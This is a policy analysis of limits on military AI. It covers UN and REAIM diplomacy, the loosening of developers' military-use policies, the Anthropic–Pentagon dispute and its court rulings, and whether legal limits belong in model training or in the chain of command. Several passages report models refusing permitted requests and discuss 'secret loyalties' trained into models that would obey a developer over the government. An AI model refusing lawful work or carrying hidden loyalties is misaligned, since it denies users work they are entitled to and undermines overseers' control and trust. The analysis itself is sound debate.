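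Under the final mandate, countries will try to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but they left open what it would contain and whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as calling the outcome a "significant achievement", while Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said "Diplomats are very slow." Nakamitsu acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

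Neither Løvold nor ABC News describes the position China took that week. China had earlier supported a ban in principle, but it defined the weapons so narrowly that a ban would affect few real ones. China might also have objected if other countries had insisted on a broader definition, but Russia and the United States resisted so openly that it did not have to reveal whether it would.

Opposing a treaty does not prove that a country has given up human control. In December 2023, the United States voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, Russia voted against it and China abstained. In 2025, the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution, even though its Directive 3000.09 still required senior review of most autonomous weapons. A government may oppose a treaty because it expects rivals to cheat or because it wants to keep its options open. Either motive makes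 future restraint less certain, but is not evidence of what the country's weapons do now.

### The summits on responsible military AI

A separate series of summits, REAIM, has produced voluntary principles instead of treaty law. China and the United States both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The organizers did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine the year before. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, supported a more detailed "blueprint for action".

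At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Support from the two strongest military powers has therefore fallen since 2023, even though these texts are not binding. A refusal to sign is weak evidence about any one weapon, but it removes an easy way to reassure rivals.

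### How fear of a rival can make the fear come true

Americans who study China could easily misjudge its regard for human oversight, because the kinds of evidence they rely on could also mislead a Chinese analyst studying the United States. That analyst would find an official statement that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, a report that new targeting doctrine anticipates full autonomy, a new four-star command for autonomous warfare, and votes against UN resolutions. The analyst might conclude that Americans have little regard for human oversight, which would be too simple given Directive 3000.09.

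Militaries advertise their weapons and hide their safeguards, which makes rivals more likely to conclude wrongly that they have given up human control. A country that wants to deter an attack has good reason to show off a swarm of 200 drones, but little reason to reveal that an officer must approve each strike, because an enemy could then try to jam that officer's radio.

This bias could decide the outcome of the stag-hunt game described earlier. With that game's payoffs, a side does better to keep its checks only if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to drop its own. Suppose a government raises its estimate from 40% to 60% after a parade and an ambiguous report about a captured drone. It would then drop its checks, which would give its rival good reason to do the same, even if the rival had not planned to. The first government would then think its fears had been correct.

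Some of this reasoning is public. Most of the Chinese authors whom Bresnick studied thought the United States was ahead in military AI, and several cited its tests of AI-enabled systems. In A Coruña, Dutch Defense Minister Ruben Brekelmans said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries did not. He added that the speed of Russian and Chinese development also made work on responsible use more urgent.

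A government that fears its rival is ahead can respond without cutting checks, for example by buying better sensors, protecting its radio links or training more reviewers. It can also look for better evidence before it changes its rules, and the intelligence collection that Trump ordered could help with that.

Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States and China discuss responsible use of decision-support systems. They think binding commitments are unlikely but hope talks could produce minimum technical standards. The two militaries could begin by telling each other who must approve an attack, which systems may fire automatically in self-defense, and how far apart their drones should stay in a crisis. Neither could verify everything it heard, but each could watch during ordinary patrols for drones that came too close.

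Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. They could use that meeting to define what counts as a "major" military action and say whether their understanding covers each strike or only the decision to start an operation.

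## How AI developers' military-use rules changed after 2024

The US military gets its most capable language models from private companies, and in 2023 at least two of those companies, OpenAI and Meta, still barred military use altogether. Since then, the main US developers have relaxed or dropped most such rules. The companies mostly gave reasons other than that the rules slowed soldiers in combat, so the changes offer little support for the speed argument.

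### Old wording and new

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No harming people, for example by using the service to "develop or use weapons" |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use of its Llama models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | The same text, with an exception for US defense and security agencies and their contractors |
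| Google, February 2025 | No weapons whose "principal purpose" is to injure people, and no surveillance that breaks international norms | No list of banned uses, but a promise of "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law |
| Anthropic, June 2024 to January 2026 | Selected agencies could analyze foreign intelligence, but could not design or use weapons or carry out malicious cyber operations | The military could also carry out offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

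OpenAI's new policy kept a ban on weapons but no longer mentioned the military, so the company could sell an army software for paperwork or cybersecurity. OpenAI said that it wanted clearer rules and that the old wording might have blocked useful work, such as the security tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril on defenses against drones, saying that AI could quickly make sense of time-sensitive data and reduce the burden on operators. Of all the companies' public explanations, this comes closest to a battlefield reason, though the stated benefit is better information sooner for operators, who remain in charge.

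Meta lets anyone download Llama, so it can't stop a user who ignores its rules. Three days before Meta announced the exception to its military-use ban, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes. The ban had kept out American contractors who obeyed it but hadn't stopped the Chinese researchers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the United States and other democracies would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world standard.

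Google had made its weapons pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested its work on Maven, which at the time analyzed drone video. When the company dropped the pledge, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. Like Hegseth's "speed wins" passage, their statement describes a race to develop and adopt technology and does not mention firing first.

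Anthropic said its 2024 exceptions would help agencies detect human trafficking, identify covert influence campaigns, and warn of possible military action. None of the four companies said its rules had delayed an operation.

### Contracts for classified networks

In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept sued to obtain. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis for tools that the military now runs on its classified networks. According to the headline of a companion article, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for AI "designed to rarely say no".

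OpenAI changed its policy 18 months before signing its defense contract, and Google did so five months before signing its own. The companies may therefore have loosened their rules to compete for defense work, although the timing can't prove it.

In February 2026, xAI reportedly agreed to let the military use its models on classified systems for anything lawful. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The contract language OpenAI published allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI soon added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

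OpenAI's limit on weapons resembles Anthropic's but restricts much less, because it forbids only what the law or Pentagon policy already forbids, and that policy, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI said it had further protection because the contract referred to the rules in force at the time and because the company kept control of its safety software. Soon after OpenAI announced the deal, which Anthropic had lost, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called these arrangements "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

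### What an "any lawful use" clause permits

In its January memorandum, the Department of War gave officials 180 days, until early July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth treated suppliers' usage limits partly as a political problem from the start. He put this order and his complaint about usage policies in the same paragraph as a ban on models with "ideological 'tuning'", under a heading about ending "utopian idealism".

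The table shows how four sets of rules would apply to three uses of a language model.

| Use | OpenAI's policy before 2024 | OpenAI's general policy from January 2024 | Anthropic's two limits | "Any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing aircraft maintenance records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking targets for an officer to approve | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if lawful |
| Directing drones that choose and attack targets by themselves | No | No | No | Yes, if lawful |

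On weapons, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed only about uses like that in the last row. An "any lawful use" clause would not exempt those drones from senior review under Directive 3000.09, but the Pentagon wrote that directive and can revise it or waive the review. The clause therefore transfers the decision about such uses from the supplier to the government. It doesn't retrain the model, so the model might still refuse a request that the contract allows.

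### How the talks with Anthropic broke down

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, since March 2025. The contract terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat those bans as a security risk at first, and one of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the bans were in force.

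In fall 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its three million personnel. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. According to Constantin's *Anthropic* (2026), the emails show that the two men were arguing less about access to Claude than about who decides how the military uses it.

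Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods and services.

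Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the following day, and the US military kept using Claude during the war.

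The talks continued even after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's basic argument is about accountability. Voters choose a president, and Congress and the courts can limit what the armed forces do, but nobody elects a software company's executives. A commander who relies on ten suppliers would also struggle to plan around ten sets of private rules on top of the law.

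A contractual limit causes delay in combat only when people don't know beforehand what it covers. "Lethal autonomous warfare" clearly includes a drone that hunts soldiers by itself, but it could also include software that controls automatic fire at crewed aircraft attacking a ship. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. A crew with 92 seconds before a missile arrives can't wait for a supplier's answer. The speed argument applies best to this part of the dispute, though a contract could also solve the problem by listing exceptions in advance. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

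The Pentagon's other example involved a real operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the case file identified the supplier as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin noted that the file contained no explanation of what had worried the executive, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

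Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses. That objection is strongest when the military has no good substitute for the software. Otherwise, it can buy from someone else. Lin wrote that it was free to do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

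### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations. In his public statement of 26 February, he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

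The experiments described earlier give some support to the reliability claim, since language models often gave different answers to the same question about escalation. But those experiments did not test Claude as part of a weapon, and the court record, as Lin describes it, includes no failure rate for that use. Because models improve, the reliability argument also makes a stronger case for a limit that expires once a model passes agreed tests than for a permanent one.

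Anthropic gave a different reason for the second limit: AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so requiring only that use be "lawful" gives Americans too little protection. Improving the model's accuracy would not resolve that objection and might strengthen it.

The limit on weapons probably did little to restrain the military at the time because, on Tan's reading of Directive 3000.09, the United States was not authorizing offensive, fully autonomous weapons anyway. The limit would have mattered more if that policy had changed, which is probably why both sides cared about it.

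### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: injunction against the designation | 8 April: designation stays in force during the case |
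| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | 13 October: Anthropic requests a rehearing |

In its brief to the D.C. Circuit in Washington, Anthropic (2026) gives the date of the injunction and states that the government had appealed by 2 April. The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the beginning. When it refused to suspend the second designation, the court weighed one company's financial losses against having a court manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

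In August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before declaring it a threat. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal.

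Some of Lin's evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because a government can distrust a supplier and still need its product. She thought it inconsistent for the government to call a company a saboteur while negotiating with it and discussing its new model, Mythos, for sensitive work.

Her ruling did not end the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, because the second designation still stood. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that the Pentagon's chief technology officer had confirmed that 90% of its classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic. Roughly a tenth of the work apparently remained about a week after the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing the company's products.

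Two weeks later, a D.C. Circuit majority upheld that designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He added that the recent dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law without any bad motive. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion under the narrower law.

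The two courts disagreed about why the government acted. The majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its views on AI regulation. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. Both motives may have played a part, since the refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude.

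Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

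### Who can change a model in military use

Between the injunction and the main rulings, the White House issued rules for suppliers. The June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. The memorandum also requires companies to get approval before altering a model in military use, according to Chen (2026) in *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*.

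These rules address a reasonable fear, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it overnight or cut off a customer, and a unit in combat might discover this only when the software fails. But Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it was deployed on the Pentagon's systems, or see what users typed. Claude Gov had a monitoring program that scored the risk of users' requests, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the program couldn't intervene. The usage policy was a contract that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

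The Pentagon then shifted its argument to future versions. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic could build new restrictions into each one, and wrote that the military can't rely on AI "trapped in amber". This is a better argument than the one about a remote off switch. A developer could make its next model more cautious about planning strikes, perhaps without intending to, and users might notice only when it refused something the previous model had done.

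Hegseth's demand for speed makes this problem worse. If a developer releases a model every 90 days and the military installs each one within 30 days, a two-year contract brings about eight new versions. Each contains the supplier's training choices, and reviewers have less than a month to find them. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies do test every new Claude model before approving it. Testing more thoroughly, and keeping the old version in service until the new one passed, would reduce the risk but slow updates.

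Both designations required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives he had considered, while the D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that he could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every use. NSPM-11 came three months after the designations and suggests one alternative, a rule against unapproved changes. Such a rule would not have removed restrictions already trained into a model, so it would have addressed only part of the Pentagon's concern.

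The memorandum also revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions on national-security AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. It leaves open how a supplier should fix a dangerous fault if officials are slow to approve the change. A rule that stops a company from weakening a system during an operation could also delay a repair.

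### Battlefield need, contracts, politics and competition

There is little public evidence that these rules slowed military operations. Anthropic said in Lin's court that, outside the contract talks, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. In its briefs, the government repeatedly cited one problem from 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military may have classified examples of delays, but it would have had good reason to show them to the judges.

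Battlefield need still explains part of the change. Drones had become a serious threat, commanders wanted software that could handle more information, and a ban on all military use kept developers from doing work that few people would object to. These were good reasons for OpenAI's first revision and Anthropic's exceptions, but weaker reasons for the Pentagon to insist on removing Anthropic's last two limits. Mass surveillance of Americans has no obvious connection to speed in combat, and the military had not publicly said it needed Claude to run a fully autonomous weapon.

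Contracts gave the Pentagon leverage, though the money was modest for companies of this size. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Much of that loss would come from Hegseth's attempt to stop defense contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. A supplier deciding whether to keep a usage limit now has to consider the business it could lose from other customers as well as the contract.

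Politics probably affected the severity of the response more than it affected the underlying disagreement. A different administration might also have wanted "any lawful use" clauses, since armed forces generally dislike suppliers' limits, but it might have ended the contract without calling the company's views a threat to American lives. The strongest sign of politics is that the ban also covered the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies with no part in combat.

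Competition among suppliers had the clearest effect on which limits survived. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other suppliers, and in January he had ordered the military to design its systems so that it could replace components quickly. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). One company's limit can restrain the military only while competitors' models are clearly worse or take time to install, which was about six months for most of the Pentagon's classified work with Claude.

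The speed argument's third premise, that rivals will drop their constraints, therefore fits the market for military AI better than it fits the public record of China's armed forces. A developer that keeps a limit alone loses the business without preventing the use. If developers all kept the same limit, they would have more bargaining power, and some of their staff seem to want this. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. But Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading of the law, Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's terms or risk being designated itself.

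## Whether limits belong in the model or in the chain of command

Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed who may limit a military AI system. Engineers and lawmakers also have to decide where to put a limit, because where they put it affects how it works. "Do not attack outside this valley" could be a tendency a developer trains into a model, a check in the software around the model, a clause in a contract, a commander's order or an act of Congress.

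| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | How fast | How it tends to fail | How a failure would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | The developer, or anyone else able to retrain the model | Days to months | The model misjudges an unfamiliar situation, or a user rewords the request | Often only when the situation arises |
| Software around the model, such as a boundary on a drone's map | Whoever controls the settings | Minutes to weeks | A sensor reports the wrong position, or someone turns the check off | Logs and inspection of the settings |
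| Contract | The supplier and the government together, though either may walk away | Weeks to months | The customer ignores it and the supplier cannot see | A leak, an audit or a lawsuit |
| Rules of engagement and orders | Commanders | Minutes to days | The order is unlawful, or does not reach the weapon | Witnesses, records and investigations |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Months to years | The wording is vague, officials waive it, or nobody enforces it | Reports to Congress, inspectors and courts |

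Limits that are hard to remove are usually also hard to correct. A commander can fix a bad order within the hour, but can cancel a good one just as quickly when losses mount. A statute is harder to change under that pressure, but a mistake in its wording may last for years.

Training is the hardest place to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz compare it with a problem from nuclear arms control. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, looked identical from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20, so experts built a detector that distinguished them by neutron emissions. No comparable measurement can show in advance that a model will behave harmfully, so a military can only sample its behavior through tests.

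### The case for the chain of command

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said in June 2026 that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself".

There are good reasons to place limits in the chain of command. A court-martial can try an officer, but nobody can punish a model. Officers who could blame a model for approving a bad strike might also check its work less carefully. And officers, unlike a developer's staff, answer to an elected president.

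Commanders often have information that the model lacks. A model may treat a request to plan a strike on a hospital as criminal even though the staff know the enemy emptied the building months ago and now fires rockets from it. A dishonest user could also describe a full hospital as empty. A model given only the request may therefore refuse a lawful strike or help with an unlawful one. Limits set by orders are also easier to plan around, because troops can learn them before a battle, whereas a model may refuse unexpectedly in the middle of one.

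But the official also repeated the common error that Directive 3000.09 keeps an operator in the loop. Legal responsibility doesn't by itself give an officer control over how the software behaves. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions "ultimately drive outcomes". A colonel may be answerable for a target classifier that a contractor trained a year earlier and have no practical way to find its flaws.

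### Replacing the soldier who could refuse

The chain of command has its own safeguard because the people in it can refuse orders. US service members must obey lawful orders, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual requires them to refuse clearly illegal ones, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked sailors. In doubtful cases, military law presumes that an order is lawful. In a November 2025 video, Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin, who both proposed military AI bills in 2026, told troops that they could refuse illegal orders. President Trump called the video seditious.

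Refusal matters most when the unlawful order comes from the top. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

Automation reduces the number of people who can refuse an order. Suppose a leader orders 200 soldiers to fire on a peaceful crowd, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. About ten would refuse, and the chance that all 200 obeyed would be less than 1 in 28,000. If one operator with the same 5% chance of refusing controls 200 armed drones that obey every command, the chance that all 200 fire is 95%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, since fear and the example of others can lead a whole unit to obey or refuse, but an order that requires many people still gives more people a chance to stop it.

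In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a replacement for this safeguard. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break the law for their users. They call an agent that is loyal regardless of the law an "AI henchman". Under earlier proposals, engineers would have had to translate statutes into code, but current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents, beginning with core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

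*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the related argument that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. It warns about military systems loyal to a single leader and about "secret loyalties" that a developer, or someone inside the company, might train into a model without the government's knowledge. Secret loyalties complicate the case for trained limits, because a developer that can train a model to refuse massacres could also train it to obey the developer. A government that relies on trained limits therefore needs independent testers and more than one supplier.

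Trained limits also work when jamming cuts the link to a person, and they can be very fast. Image software on a drone can check for a crowd in a fraction of a second, so the speed argument's first premise, that constraints take time, mostly doesn't apply to this kind of constraint. A language model that reasons through a legal question step by step takes longer.

### A drone out of contact

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy an ammunition store in a warehouse. Recent video shows nobody nearby. Ten minutes after launch, jamming cuts the link. Shelling elsewhere then drives 60 villagers into the warehouse yard, ten minutes before the drone is due. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive. But the commander doesn't know about the villagers and couldn't reach the drone anyway.

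If all the limits sit in the chain of command, the outcome depends on what the commander ordered before launch. A drone ordered to continue after losing contact will hit the warehouse. Ordering it to abort will spare the villagers, but the enemy can then protect any target with a jammer. Directive 3000.09's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons doesn't help, because a person selected the warehouse.

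If the limit is built into the drone, its image software breaks off the attack when it detects civilians near the target, and the drone flies to an empty field the commander chose beforehand. The software may miss people under a roof or in smoke, or mistake soldiers for civilians.

The table uses invented figures to compare these rules for 100 such flights. It assumes that civilians have gathered at ten of the targets, and that the onboard check detects 80% of the crowds and wrongly breaks off 10% of the other attacks.

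| Rule after the link fails | Attacks on targets with crowds | Other attacks abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as ordered | 10 | 0 |
| Always abort | 0 | 90 |
| Break off if the drone detects a crowd | 2 | 9 |

The onboard check prevents eight of the ten attacks on crowds and gives up only a tenth as many other attacks as the strict abort rule. If it detected only 30% of crowds, it would prevent three. In practice, accuracy can depend heavily on conditions. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Newer software is probably more accurate, but a military would have to measure that accuracy in the places where it will fight.

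The drone also has no information about how important the target is. A commander might lawfully accept some risk to civilians to destroy missiles about to hit a city, but not to destroy a few crates of rifle ammunition. The two designs therefore work best together. Before launch, the commander can make the legal judgment by setting how many people near the target would require the drone to break off the attack, so the drone only has to count them.

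The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would push designers toward such a combination. One clause bars a drone that loses communications from choosing new targets by itself, but that wouldn't save the villagers, because the commander had already chosen the warehouse. Another requires a commander's review before the system does anything likely to cause more civilian harm than the law and the commander's intent allow. A drone that can't get this review would have to stop, so the clause in effect requires a check built into the drone, which would work only if the drone could tell that the villagers were there.

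Schiff's bill also requires target-selection records detailed enough for later review. A one-way attack drone that is out of contact would probably destroy its latest records along with the target. Investigators would then have to rely on satellite images and survivors' accounts to learn that the onboard check had failed.

### Can a model judge what is lawful?

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects to using statistical inference in place of the qualitative judgments that the law of war requires. It warns that protection for civilians will weaken if states treat a model's probabilities as legal assessments.

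This is a serious objection to letting a model decide whether expected civilian deaths are excessive, a question on which experienced lawyers can disagree. The objection is much weaker when the order is to shoot prisoners. A model doesn't need to master the whole law of war to recognize a clear crime, just as a private doesn't need to be a lawyer to have a duty to refuse. But the model does need accurate facts, and someone who wants its help with a crime may lie about them.

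The consequences of a model's errors also depend on whether its objections block strikes or send them for review. Suppose staff propose 1,000 strikes, of which 20 are unlawful, and a model objects to 80% of the unlawful strikes and 5% of the lawful ones. It raises 65 objections, of which 16 are correct. If each objection blocks a strike, the military loses 49 lawful strikes. If a lawyer instead spends ten minutes reviewing each objection, the reviews take about 11 hours of work, and competent lawyers can release most of the lawful strikes.

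The model would also miss four unlawful strikes. If officers treated unflagged strikes as legally cleared, they might check those four less carefully than they would have without the model. A safer design would let the model flag strikes as potentially unlawful but never label one lawful, and people would still review every target. This protects civilians better than using the model to approve strikes, but saves less time.

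### Dividing the work

A mixed design can put each limit where it fits best. Software around the model can enforce boundaries and time limits, which need no legal judgment. Commanders can set those limits for each mission and weigh military advantage against harm to civilians. Training can teach the model to refuse clear crimes, even when a commander orders them.

Testing and disclosure would make refusals less surprising. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require a standard document called a model card for every military AI system before the government awards a contract. The card would list gaps in the training data, known failures, conditions that worsen performance, and uses for which the military should not field the system. Developers could also list the requests a model is trained to refuse, so that units learn about them during their own training.

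Overrides are the hardest part to design. When a model makes an ordinary mistaken refusal, a named officer could override it on the record, so the operation could continue and the officer would remain accountable. But if the president or a general gives an illegal order, letting the chain of command override the refusal defeats its purpose. Congress could write into law a short list of such crimes that models must refuse to assist, and forbid anyone from overriding those refusals. An elected body would then set the limits, which answers much of the Pentagon's complaint about private companies setting them. Models could still wrongly refuse lawful orders, so the list should include only acts that are easy to recognize and almost never lawful.

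The White House's June 2026 memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command. A model that refuses only orders that no officer may lawfully give would arguably meet that standard, though officials who want complete obedience may disagree. Funding is another obstacle. A separate Just Security article argued that AI capabilities for complying with the law of war and protecting civilians remain underfunded.

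### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision in autonomous lethal engagements. The group says people need about three seconds to form even a basic understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. Commanders who waived the rule would have to notify Congress.

The earlier missile example shows why the group exempts time-critical defenses, since even a five-second delay would halve the ship's shots at the faster missile. In other cases, the rule would mainly require someone to justify removing the human decision, whereas without the rule commanders might have to justify keeping it.

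The five-second rule would do little to slow mass targeting. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn declaration, quoted by Just Security, that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped deploy munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. Five seconds per target adds up to less than three hours of one person's time. The rule probably wouldn't apply to those strikes anyway, because people approved them. The 20-second reviews in Gaza that an Israeli officer described would also meet the rule.

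The rule would also need to cover targets that arrive together. If 20 appear at once and one operator has the same five seconds for all of them, each gets a quarter of a second. When a drone loses its link, no operator can use the five seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, but also a case in which mistakes are especially dangerous because no one can intervene. Under its rule, a drone that had lost its link could not fire on a target that no person had selected, unless a commander had waived the requirement.

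### The 2026 defense bills

None of the Senate bills that Just Security compared specifies how much time an operator needs. The Senate Armed Services Committee drew on most of them in June for its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. That version's central phrase, "ultimate human responsibility", comes from another Senate bill, Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The House wrote looser requirements.

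| | Senate committee's bill | House's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | The Pentagon must update Directive 3000.09 to address human responsibility and intervention |
| Software that recommends targets | Covered by the oversight rules | Covered by the required update |
| Outright bans | AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, certain domestic surveillance, and lethal force without appropriate human judgment | None of these |
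| Learning from failures | A repository of incidents | A program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities |

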